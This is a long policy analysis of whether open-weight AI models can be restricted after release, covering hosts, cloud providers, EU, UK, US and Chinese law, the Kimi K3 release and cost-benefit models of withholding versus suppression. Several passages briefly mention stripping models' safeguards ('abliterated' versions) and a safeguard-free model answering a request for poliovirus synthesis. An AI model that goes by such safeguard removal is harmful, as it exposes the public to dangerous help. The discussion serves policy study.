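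For the largest models, companies that rent out computing power are better placed than file hosts to restrict use. Someone who wants the files only has to find one willing host, anywhere in the world, once, but someone who rents machines to run the model needs the provider's cooperation for as long as it runs. Anyone with an ordinary drive can store 500 gigabytes, whereas relatively few companies rent out groups of linked data-centre processors, and those companies usually ask for a name and a means of payment.

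Inference providers have the most control because they run models on their own machines and sell the outputs. They know which models they offer and can stop offering one immediately. Cloud providers that rent out whole machines usually don't examine what customers load onto them. They could search customers' disks for files whose hashes match known models, but they would have to inspect a great deal of lawful private data, and a customer could evade the search by encrypting the files. A cloud provider would probably act on a complaint or on signs of an attack, after the customer had used the model for some time.

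One provider's refusal to host a model also achieves little if its competitors keep offering it. Seven providers were selling access to Kimi K3 when Willison described it, and all of them would have had to refuse, along with any others willing to host it. Models small enough to run on a laptop can be used without a provider.

Compression puts models beyond the providers' reach by letting them run on less hardware. According to Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, some models that once needed data-centre hardware can already run on ordinary business computers. By the formula above, a trillion-parameter model needs 25 processors at 16 bits per weight and 7 at 4 bits. The smallest version of Kimi K2.6, at 235 gigabytes, would just fit on three, although a fourth would leave room for longer conversations. But a model compressed that much may lose the difficult skills that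 made it hazardous.

Falling hardware prices can have the same effect. If suitable hardware halved in price every year, the $240,000 server would cost $30,000 after three years, which a small criminal business could afford. A refusal by cloud providers therefore works best in the first months after a release, when the model is also most likely to exceed what defenders have prepared for.

### How much use passes through hosts?

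If hosted services refused to run a model, most users would be affected only if most people use open-weight models through those services, and nobody knows whether they do. The most quoted figure comes from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. Uren (2026), writing in Lawfare about a US congressional report, says that in August 60 per cent of American token requests on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

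This figure is the open-weight share of OpenRouter's traffic. It doesn't show what share of all open-weight use goes through hosts, because a router records only hosted use. OpenRouter's customers may also be unrepresentative, since people who use a marketplace probably compare prices more than most people do, and American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. A few companies with heavy automated workloads can account for more tokens than thousands of individuals.

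In a 2026 report, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House's committee on China find that much American use of Chinese open-weight models is "hard to track". According to Uren, they warn that router data could "drastically understate" how common these models are, because companies can run them on their own machines. Companies can also build the models into other products. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 as the base for its own coding model. Programmers who used that model were using a derivative of Kimi, but probably weren't included in any count of Kimi's users.

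Political pressure may persuade large companies to stop using a model even when they can still obtain and run it. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Cursor told the committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". Nobody had removed the weights or cut off Cursor's computing power. Political pressure may not be the only reason, because Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, develops competing models. Still, a company with customers, lawyers and a head office has much more to lose than a criminal gang by using a model its government disapproves of.

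### Who is stopped?

Whether lost convenience matters depends on who wants the model. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, argues that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague, and proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Zhang wrote for developers deciding whether to publish weights, but these attributes are just as useful for judging a removal. Skill and time matter most for finding and installing a model, while infrastructure and money matter most for running a large one.

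Curious users have little of any of these and no particular plan. They try a model because they saw it on a trending list or in a video. If the page is gone, most will try something else, so removal greatly reduces how many of them use the model. It prevents much less harm than that reduction suggests, because nearly all of them would have done no serious harm. The exceptions are people like the isolated user Hunter worries about.

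Opportunistic users want to do something harmful, such as run a scam or make abusive pictures, but have little skill or time. Removing a model's page will stop some of them. Others will ask for help on a forum, where Lin and colleagues found experienced users teaching newcomers, and can then run a small model on whatever computer they have. A very large model is harder to run because they would have to rent several processors and get them working together. If no inference provider offered the model, most opportunistic users would probably settle for a weaker one. Removal would then prevent only the harm they could do with the removed model but not with the weaker one.

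Removal may also send such users to more dangerous sources. All five malicious models that Düzgün found were on pages advertising "uncensored" or "abliterated" versions. If hubs deleted the well-known uploaders' versions, people who still wanted one would have to trust less familiar accounts and websites, and some would get a virus along with the model. That risk might discourage a scammer, but a security researcher with a legitimate use for the model would face the same risk.

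Skilled attackers, such as an established ransomware gang, lose little when a hub takes down a page. They can find a torrent and use the original file's published hash to confirm that nobody has tampered with the copy. DoorDash, the American delivery company, told the House committees that it checks its model files the same way. Running the largest models is harder, because a gang needs computing power and doesn't want to rent it under its own name. It might use stolen credentials to rent processors at a victim's expense until the victim or the provider noticed the bill. The fake OpenAI file stole stored credentials, so HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it to replace their cloud providers' access tokens. Providers can make the gang's work slower, riskier and more expensive, which helps if defenders are installing a fix at the time, but they can't count on preventing it.

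Removals make no practical difference to state-backed groups. They have skilled staff, money and years to work with, and many can use their own government's data centres. A well-organised intelligence service could download every important open-weight model on the day of release, in case it was later removed.

### Can removal advertise a file?

Removing a model could also make more people want it, as the publicity around WizardLM 2 and LLaMA may have done. Neither case shows how many more people downloaded the model as a result, because both models were already famous.

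The five malicious models provide a small piece of evidence in the other direction. When Düzgün published the findings on 27 November, the models had 2,428 downloads. Hugging Face had disabled them by 29 November, and by then the total had reached 2,807, according to 黃 (2026), in *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*, an article for the Hong Kong news site HK01. That is 379 more downloads over a day or two, whereas Mir2k's two models alone had averaged about 390 a day before the publicity. So there was no sign of a rush, and some of the people who downloaded the models after the findings came out were probably security researchers. But few people would want a model that steals their passwords, and a forbidden model with impressive abilities would be more tempting.

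Even a real surge of interest wouldn't necessarily cancel the effect of removal. Suppose that removal stops a share *f* of the people who want a model, while publicity increases the number who want it by a share *g*. Fewer people end up using the model as long as (1 + *g*)(1 − *f*) is less than 1, or

*g* < *f* / (1 − *f*)

If removal stops 90 per cent of the people who try to get and run a model, the number trying has to grow tenfold before removal becomes self-defeating. If removal stops only 20 per cent, the number has to grow by 25 per cent. A little publicity could undo the benefit for a small language model that anybody can strip of its safeguards and run at home. A trillion-parameter model that no inference provider will host could attract a lot of attention without gaining many users.

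The formula treats all users alike, but publicity may attract some kinds of users more than others. Most readers of a newspaper story about a banned model are just curious, and a missing download page will usually stop them. A specialist article that gives the file's exact name and hash is more useful to someone who knows what to do with them.

Hubs can limit the effect by removing hazardous models quietly. They and the researchers have to publicise malware removals because people who have already run the file need to clean their computers and change their passwords, but people who hold hazardous weights don't need a warning for their own protection.

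## What does enforcement add when the law forbids a model?

A hub that removes a model under its own rules can later restore it, and its competitors can keep offering the same files. A legal ban requires every company under a government's jurisdiction to stop offering the model at the same time. As an invented example, suppose seven providers host a model and each has an 80 per cent chance of dropping it voluntarily. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven drop it is 0.8⁷, or about 21 per cent. If a ban raises each provider's chance to 99 per cent, the chance that all seven drop it rises to about 93 per cent. One more provider in a country without the ban could undo much of this effect, although customers would have to find that provider and trust it with their data.

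A ban has less hold over people who keep the files at home. Someone who thinks only about costs and benefits will break a ban if

*b* > *p* × *F*

where *b* is the benefit of breaking it, *p* the chance of getting caught and *F* the cost of the penalty. A regulator will almost certainly notice a company that advertises a banned model, so even a moderate fine outweighs the profit. If the police catch one private holder in 100,000, a penalty that would cost the holder $1 million has an expected cost of only $10. Many people obey laws without doing this sum, but anyone who wants a model for a crime is already prepared to break one.

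### MacCarthy's case for a ban

The threat of export controls backs the US government's voluntary review of new models, so HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, objects to the apparent exemption for open-weight models. MacCarthy wants Congress to make such reviews mandatory and extend them to those models.

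He then argues that a mandatory review has no force unless the government bans the models that fail it. To use a banned model, he says, people would have to get the weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft. A US ban can reach all of these companies. It would drive the model underground and make it as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as a market in stolen credit cards.

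He thinks the weak point is jurisdiction, because US law can't easily reach offshore data centres and their customers. He proposes cooperating with China, which already works with the United States against child abuse networks and scam centres. China would have a reason to cooperate, he adds, if every model had to pass the review before anyone could offer it on the American market.

MacCarthy overstates how much people depend on model hubs and cloud services, because they can download a small model by torrent and run it on a laptop. His claim is much more accurate for models with trillions of parameters.

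He also answers the objection that reviewing open-weight models is pointless because anyone can remove their safeguards. He says people can defeat a closed model's safeguards too, by distilling the model or training it further. The comparison is poor, because the developer of a closed model can watch for such training on its own servers and close the account, and distillation produces a different model. A better answer is to review the model with its safeguards already removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, because their removal matters less if the resulting model isn't dangerous.

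### Whom would a ban stop?

MacCarthy quotes a reply from Tony Peng, a journalist who covers AI, that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a US ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers" while bad actors abroad downloaded the model anyway. MacCarthy compares this argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He says governments ban guns, copyright infringement and child abuse images even though some people break each of these laws.

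A law can be worth having even if some people evade it, but a ban on model weights is harder to enforce than a ban on guns. Somebody has to manufacture each gun and carry it across a border, while copying a file costs almost nothing. Copyright is the closer comparison, and illegal file-sharing has survived decades of enforcement.

Peng is right about speed for famous models, but "only" goes too far, because some people who want to run scams or make abusive pictures live in the United States and rely on the same hubs and hosts as everyone else. Amodei similarly argues that barring American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop criminals. That argument is sound against such a ban, but it doesn't settle the case for MacCarthy's proposal. His proposal would also take services away from criminals, though how much that achieves depends on the harm.

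| Harm | Who causes it | What a ban adds | What lawful users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of children or of real people | Many people with little skill | A good deal, since hubs, payment firms and police can all act | Little, if the ban covers only models made for the purpose |
| Scams and simple hacking | Many opportunists | Something for large models, little for small ones | Cheap tools for small firms |
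| Attacks by established gangs | A few skilled groups, often abroad | Higher costs for computing power | Tools for defenders |
| A biological weapon | Perhaps one person or group | Too little to rely on | Some research |
| Reliance on foreign models that may have hidden flaws | Law-abiding companies | A great deal, because they obey | Cheap models |

Peng's objection supports a ban in the last row, where the worry is that American companies depend on Chinese software. A ban would reduce that dependence even if only law-abiding companies followed it. Much of the debate in Washington is about this worry, which has little to do with whether the weights are hazardous.

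Biology is the hardest case. MacCarthy cites Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, who told a Chinese model stripped of its safeguards that he wanted to start a pandemic, asked how to make poliovirus, and got an answer. This shows that the model would answer such a request, but not that the answer would have worked or that it went beyond a textbook. If a model really could help, a ban that stopped eight of ten would-be attackers would prevent a lot of harm, though the two who got round it would probably be the most capable.

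### What can "recall" mean in EU law?

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act explicitly lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on such models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that ignores a request up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

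The Act defines recall for AI systems (finished products) but not for models. Recall is any measure meant to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. None of these works well on downloaded weights. A user can return the files and keep a copy, and the developer cannot remotely disable the model on the user's machine.

But the definition refers to what a measure aims to achieve, so the Commission could perhaps accept steps the provider can take. The provider could delete the official files, ask hubs and hosts to remove their copies, and write to everyone who registered for a download. This might reach most of the people who have the weights if the release was strictly gated, but after a public release the weights would still be in circulation even if the provider did everything the Commission asked.

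Article 93 also applies only to the provider, so the Commission couldn't use it against someone like alpindale who had only re-uploaded a model. The Commission might turn to the Digital Services Act, which can make hosts liable for illegal content once they know about it, but lawyers could dispute whether a withdrawn model is illegal content. Article 93 wouldn't apply to most people who remove a model's refusals either. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing refusals takes far less.

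The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates that the Chinese models trained with the most computing power used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The largest open-weight models may therefore fall under these duties, but a fine is harder to collect from a company with no assets in Europe.

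### The British offence

British ministers chose a much narrower target in their Crime and Policing Bill, which they introduced in February 2025. It contains an offence of making, adapting, possessing, supplying or offering to supply a tool for generating sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The definition covers programs and electronic information made or adapted for this purpose, so it can include a small add-on file of weights. It doesn't cover a general image generator that somebody could misuse.

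The hubs' rules also depend on a model's purpose, but a prosecutor can look beyond the name and description on the model's page. The pictures used to train the model, or messages in which its maker discussed it, may show what it was for. Giving the file an innocuous name would therefore protect an uploader less in court than on Hugging Face.

The offence also covers possession, which hubs can't control. Police searching a suspect's computer for abuse images can also look for the tools, using hashes to recognise known ones. They will still find only a fraction of the copies. But the law gives people who might have downloaded such a model out of curiosity a reason not to, and hubs can remove one without having to consider lawful uses.

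Parliament was still debating the bill at the end of 2025, so any record of prosecutions covers at most a few months, which is too short to show whether the offence deters people. The offence is easier to justify than a ban on hacking models because almost nobody has a good reason to own a tool for making these images. The main exception is safety testing, and in November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised organisations check whether models can produce them.

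### American export rules and published weights

American export rules generally don't apply to published information. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule introduced the first licence requirement for model weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the requirement covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded any model whose weights were public.

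*The open weight paradox* criticises this exclusion for leaving most open AI development outside the controls. A developer needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them openly. The Commerce Department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce eased its block on Anthropic's Mythos but major questions remain* gives a more practical reason, which is that nobody can contain weights once they are public. That is a good reason not to control models that are already public, but it doesn't explain why developers should be free to publish new ones.

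The rule never had much effect. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) dates the rescission to that announcement, but according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the formal rescission came only in November 2026.

A Commerce Department order in June 2026 made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026) warns that if the department now regards models as controlled technology, the precedent could reach far beyond Anthropic. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada has sued to have the order struck down, partly on the ground that it exceeds the department's legal powers. As the Harvard Law Review essay on the order points out,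 the rules don't establish that access to a model is an export. A foreigner who downloads published weights clearly receives something, but the rules exclude published information. The government has therefore claimed power over hosted models, which their developers can withdraw anyway, but not over published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

### Where can export controls work?

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that controls can still work after a developer has lost control of its weights, but only at a few chokepoints. Controls on the download itself are nearly useless once copies are abroad. Controls on the publisher work only if the publisher is within the government's reach and hasn't yet published.

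The United States could impose controls on model hubs, because the best known is an American company, but export law is poorly suited to this. According to an article in Just Security, export law deals with foreign recipients, so it does little about a scammer inside the country, and developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would end open access.

Controls on computing power are more promising. In November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on data centres outside China that rent advanced chips to Chinese companies. Exporters need a licence to supply such a data centre if they know it provides, or will provide, Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the department's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 of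 them. At 400 trillion operations a second each, 760 chips would take just over two years to train a model that requires 2 × 10²⁵ operations. A developer of leading models would almost certainly need more chips.

The rule took effect on 19 November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already serving Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. A person familiar with Moonshot said the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was already late, and a source said the rule could delay it into 2027.

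These controls delay the training of models, so they are closer to withholding than to suppression. They delay a harmless translation model as much as one that can break into networks. The delay may not last, because Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese company Huawei on systems that use its chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 will be critical for showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

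The rule may not survive in court, either. The department had advised that renting out computing power wasn't an export, and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, which Congress hasn't passed. The department now says its 2023 rules already prohibited the practice, a position that National Law Review suggests will surprise many of the companies involved.

### Kimi K3: eleven days in July

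Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. For eleven days people could use the model through Moonshot, which as far as anyone knows still had the only copies of the weights. That period was the best opportunity any government would have to stop the release.

Politicians noticed the model at once. Within a day it had replaced Fable 5 at the top of a well-known coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that by 20 July US officials were considering options including limits on government purchases and warnings about cybersecurity. The Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese AI companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist, the year before.

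By 24 July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had accused Moonshot of distilling American models on a large scale, according to *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and blacklisting would be "on the table". A year earlier, Kratsios had suggested that the administration opposed export controls on open-weight models (Export Compliance Daily, *White House Official*, 2025).

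The government imposed none of these measures, and Moonshot published the weights on 27 July as planned. The measures probably wouldn't have prevented publication anyway. The Entity List mainly restricts what others may supply to a company, and Moonshot didn't need American supplies to upload files it already had. Sanctions can go further, but the statute behind most of them exempts "informational materials". In 2020 American judges relied partly on that exemption when they blocked the first Trump administration's attempt to ban the Chinese-owned app TikTok. The government could have tried to stop Hugging Face from hosting Kimi K3, but Moonshot could then have used a Chinese hub or a torrent.

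The Chinese government could have stopped the release, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. Chinese officials were reportedly talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai that same month about limiting the transfer of weights abroad, according to Trivium China's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments*. But on 17 July Xi Jinping had publicly urged an audience at a Shanghai conference to encourage open source, though he also warned about the pace of AI.

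Once the weights were public, a US ban would have had to specify what it covered. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises three cases: an American company running the model on its own servers, a version that an American start-up had improved, and a derivative hosted in Europe. Such cases aren't rare, since Alibaba's Qwen models alone are the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Atlantic Council would rather have prosecutors deal with what people do with a model than ban the model.

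### American policy after the release

The US government had not imposed a general ban by the autumn. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found that by mid-October it hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. Officials later considered making American companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. They wanted to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Such a rule would put pressure on companies like Airbnb, which runs its customer service on Qwen, but not on criminals, who wouldn't disclose which models they use.

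In November the Republican chairs of the two House committees that had investigated Chinese models called for a ban on them in federal systems and federal contract work. They also want critical infrastructure operators to remove the models from sensitive functions, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The government had already excluded DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies. A procurement ban is easy to enforce because the government controls its computers and contracts. It might protect a power station from a flaw hidden in a model, but it would not protect the station from an attacker who uses the same model.

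Industry continued to resist anything broader. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). By then the November chip rule was the strongest measure the US government had taken against Chinese open-weight developers, and it didn't apply to models already public.

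### China's draft controls

China moved closer to controlling publication itself. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed 40 additions to the country's list of controlled technologies, 14 of them outright prohibitions and 26 subject to a licence. Developers would need a licence to export the weights of a large model that meets any one of three criteria:

- at least 10²⁶ operations in training;
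- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten on measures such as performance, safety or volume of use.

No released Chinese model is thought to meet the first criterion, and ChinaTalk counts only four since mid-2024 that meet the second, including Kimi K3. Developers could avoid the second criterion by building models just under its limit. The third is much broader, because rankings disagree and a model might qualify by doing well on a single narrow measure.

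If this rule had been in force in July, Moonshot would probably have needed permission to publish Kimi K3, and the Chinese government could have used the eleven days to refuse it. The draft doesn't cover weights that are already public, so nobody would have to attempt the impossible task of recalling them. But this exemption also gives developers a reason to publish large models before the final version takes effect.

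Since 16 October, exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies beforehand, including some made without a contract. According to ChinaTalk, the no-contract category may refer to open publication, because a developer that posts weights online signs no contract with the people who download them.

The controls on large models seem mainly intended to protect intellectual property. A model's size or rank is only a rough guide to its danger, and a small model trained on hazardous biological data could meet none of the three criteria. Shivam reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and APIs, and that the public consultation ran until 15 November. Under rules like these, the strongest Chinese models could become available to the rest of the world only as hosted services,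 which would let Chinese companies cut off foreign customers as the US government did in June.

A developer could still try to publish the weights only inside China, but they could leak, as with any gated release, and far more people would receive them.

### Licences, penalties and free speech

A US law requiring permission to publish weights would face a constitutional problem that China's government doesn't have. American courts call such a requirement a prior restraint and are more suspicious of it than of a penalty after publication. When the government prosecutes a publisher, the public can see the material and the government has to prove its case, whereas an official who refuses a licence can keep the material from everyone before any court has looked at it. Officials also have little reason to grant a licence, because people will blame them for a disaster but seldom for blocking a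 useful model.

Prosecution for releasing weights comes after copies have spread. Only a licensing requirement applies while the developer still has the sole copy, which makes it more effective than prosecution but, as a prior restraint, harder to defend in court. Judges sometimes allow prior restraints when the danger seems great enough. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information.

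All this matters only if weights count as speech. The main precedent concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student who needed the State Department's permission in the 1990s to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The department refused, Bernstein sued, and a district court held that the program's source code, like the paper, was speech. One Lawfare essay discusses the case and argues that there is no general right to distribute weights, because people write and read source code but nobody can read trillions of numbers set by a training program. Another Lawfare essay argues that language models are themselves a form of "pure speech", though it admits that the point is contestable and that governments can still regulate AI systems.

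Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks the question is unsettled and that any licensing scheme should include free-speech protections regardless. The Supreme Court described suitable protections in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to issue a licence or go to court within a short, fixed time, and had to prove that the film was unprotected. The court then had to decide promptly. A similar scheme for weights would limit the harm from a timid or political licensing office, but it would give testers little time to find serious problems.

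A ban on hosting, like MacCarthy's, might be easier to defend, especially against a foreign model. Moonshot has no free-speech rights under the US Constitution when it publishes from China, although American hubs and users could assert their own. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The court relied on the government's concern about Chinese access to users' data. Banning a model because of what it can write would be closer to restricting content, so the government couldn't count on the same result.

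The TikTok ban also depended on the government's willingness to enforce it, since companies at a chokepoint obey a ban quickly but stop just as quickly when the government loses interest. Apple and Google removed the app from their American stores that month and restored it in February, after President Trump declined to enforce the law.

### The gun files of 2013

A dispute over 3D-printed guns shows how these rules work once a dangerous file is public. In early May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, published designs for the Liberator, a 3D-printable plastic pistol. On 8 May the State Department told the group to take the files down until officials had decided whether it needed an export licence. The group complied, but by then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times in about two days, and copies were on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Even if each downloader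 had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of re-sharing the files, independently of the others, the chance that no public copy survived would have been about 0.005 per cent.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and the next year a federal appeals court refused to suspend the licence requirement while the case continued. Two of the three judges reasoned that the harm to the group would be temporary if it eventually won, but files published in the meantime would stay online for ever even if it lost. The third judge thought the requirement looked like an unconstitutional prior restraint, a question the majority never decided. Copies of the original files circulated throughout the case.

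The government agreed in 2018 to let the group publish, and the group posted its files again on 27 July. Four days later, after several states had sued, a judge in Seattle blocked the agreement. Control over the files then passed to the Commerce Department. After more litigation, the department's current rule took effect in 2021. It requires a licence from anyone who wants to post printer-ready gun files online.

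The Commerce rule removes gun files from the exclusion for published information. The department could try to do the same for the weights of models above some level of capability, so that an American developer would need a licence before publishing them. Gun files are a narrow category that officials can recognise by their contents. To license weights, officials would first have to test what each model can do, and then persuade a court that the danger justified the delay.

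## When is each strategy worth its cost?

Whether a danger justifies a delay depends on both what lawful users would lose and what criminals would gain. Nobody has measured either quantity for a real model, so the numbers in the calculations below are invented for illustration. The calculations also put harm and benefit in the same unit, which hides disagreement about how much useful medical research would make up for a fraud.

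### Monthly harm and benefit

Suppose a model's published weights cause harm *h* and bring benefit *b* each month, and that after *M* months another developer publishes an equivalent model. From then on, it makes no difference whether the first developer published. For a developer at the frontier, estimates of the open-weight lag suggest that *M* is roughly three to seven.

Withholding the weights prevents the harm and forgoes the benefit until then. Compared with unrestricted release, it gains

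*M*(*h* − *b*)

Suppression prevents only a share *s* of the harm, and it destroys a share *c* of the lawful benefit. It gains

*M*(*s* × *h* − *c* × *b*)

Let *M* be 4 months and *h* be 100. Suppose suppression stops a fifth of the harm (*s* = 0.2), because most of the harm comes from skilled users who find another copy. Suppose it also eliminates four fifths of the benefit (*c* = 0.8), because law-abiding companies comply.

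| | General model (*b* = 60) | Model with no lawful use (*b* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding | 4 × (100 − 60) = +160 | 4 × 100 = +400 |
| Suppression | 4 × (20 − 48) = −112 | 4 × 20 = +80 |

The general model does more harm than good, so its developer should have withheld it. But once the weights are out, trying to suppress them makes matters worse, because lawful users lose 48 a month and the harm falls by only 20. A government that did not stop the release in time would do better to leave the model alone and spend on defences what it would have spent on suppression.

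When a model has no lawful use, even a weak removal is worth carrying out if it doesn't cost too much. If staff and lawyers cost 100, the removal is worth it when an equivalent model takes six months to appear, because the gain is then 120, but not when one appears after four months.

Before counting such costs, suppression is worthwhile when *s*/*c* is greater than *b*/*h*, meaning that the removal is selective enough to make up for the good the model does. Here *s*/*c* is 0.25, well below the *b*/*h* of 0.6. A ban that companies obey and criminals ignore will usually have a low *s*/*c*.

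Selective removal can be better than withholding. Suppose another general model brings benefits of 150 a month and causes harm of 100. Withholding it would lose a net 200 over four months. If a hub instead leaves the original online and deletes only the derivatives made for abuse, it might prevent 30 per cent of the harm and lose 2 per cent of the benefit. Compared with removing nothing, that gains 4 × (30 − 3) = 108. The 30 per cent is plausible only for derivatives that are hard to remake, such as a model of a private person.

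The formula understates the gain from withholding, because a developer that keeps its weights can still offer a hosted model. If hosted access preserves 70 per cent of the first model's benefit and allows 10 per cent of its harm, withholding gains 4 × (90 − 18) = 288 instead of 160. Most of the remaining loss falls on people who need to alter the model or can't send their data to someone else's servers.

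The calculation is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that withholding delays everyone equally. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), the closest published parallel, assumes that attackers can obtain a substitute independently of the release. If attackers would have an equivalent after one month and lawful users only after four, withholding prevents harm of 100 but loses benefit of 240. If a developer is mainly worried about a foreign intelligence service that has good models of its own, withholding may therefore delay only the defenders.

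### A small chance of a large loss

Some harms happen all at once rather than building up month by month. A model might be useful for a year and then help someone cause a disaster, or it might never do so.

Suppose that a model brings 50 a month for 12 months and has a 10 per cent chance of causing a loss of 2,000. If the developer releases it at once, and removals would prevent a share *s* of the loss, the expected value is

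600 − 0.1 × 2,000 × (1 − *s*) = 600 − 200(1 − *s*)

Alternatively, the developer tests the model for two months and releases it only if it is safe. Nine times in ten it is, and ten months of benefit remain, so the expected value is

0.9 × 500 = 450

Immediate release is worth 400 if removals prevent none of the loss and 500 if they prevent half of it. It is worth the same as waiting when removals prevent a quarter of the loss (*s* = 0.25). Waiting is better if they prevent less than that, and immediate release is better if they prevent more.

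If the model is safe, waiting deprives the public of two months of benefit, an expected loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90. If the model is dangerous, waiting deprives the public of the whole year's benefit, an expected loss of 0.1 × 600 = 60. Waiting is worthwhile only if the loss it avoids, 200(1 − *s*), exceeds the total of 150.

This calculation favours removals because it assumes that they do no damage to lawful use. Suppose the danger is discovered after two months, and the removals then destroy 80 per cent of the remaining benefit. That lowers the value of immediate release by 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 = 40. Waiting is now better unless removals can prevent at least 45 per cent of the loss.

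The case for waiting also depends on how long the tests take. If removals don't reduce the harm, testing first is better than immediate release only if the tests take less than about three months. A developer that tests for half a year would lose more benefit than the expected harm it prevented, unless the possible loss was much larger than 2,000.

### What is it worth to find out first?

Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly in work about forests and wild land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher introduced "quasi-option value", the value of learning more before making a choice that can't be undone. Claude Henry published a related analysis the same year.

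OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner can preserve or clear for farming. If the forest turns out to contain very valuable genetic information, preserving it is worth 320, against 140 for clearing it later. If not, preserving it is worth only 60. An owner who commits today to preserving it forever will get 320 or 60. An owner who preserves it for now and decides later will get 320 or 140, because she can clear it in the second case. The gain from deciding later depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn, so delay achieves nothing if nobody can find out more by waiting.

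*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) shows that the same mathematics describes a company deciding whether to build a factory now or wait until it knows the price of its product. A developer that keeps a model's weights private for two more months has a similar option, because it can still publish them later.

In the two-month test example, delay by itself would lose 100 in benefit. The test result is worth 150, because one time in ten it avoids a loss of 2,000 while giving up 500 in benefit. The net gain is therefore 50, the difference between 450 and 400. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, warn against confusing the value of information with the net gain from waiting, since only the net gain can be negative. They also quote Arrow and Fisher's caution that an irreversible action may still be the right one. Irreversibility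 lowers the benefit of acting, and people then weigh the remaining benefit against the costs as usual.

Effective removals make a release somewhat more reversible, which reduces the value of testing before release. If removals could prevent a quarter of the loss, the test result would be worth 100, equal to the cost of the delay.

The most serious theoretical objection to waiting is that the information may come only from acting, which would strengthen the case for some early action. An oil company, for example, may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is any oil under the seabed. Fisher and Hanemann distinguish such cases from those in which people can learn without acting, such as through a research programme.

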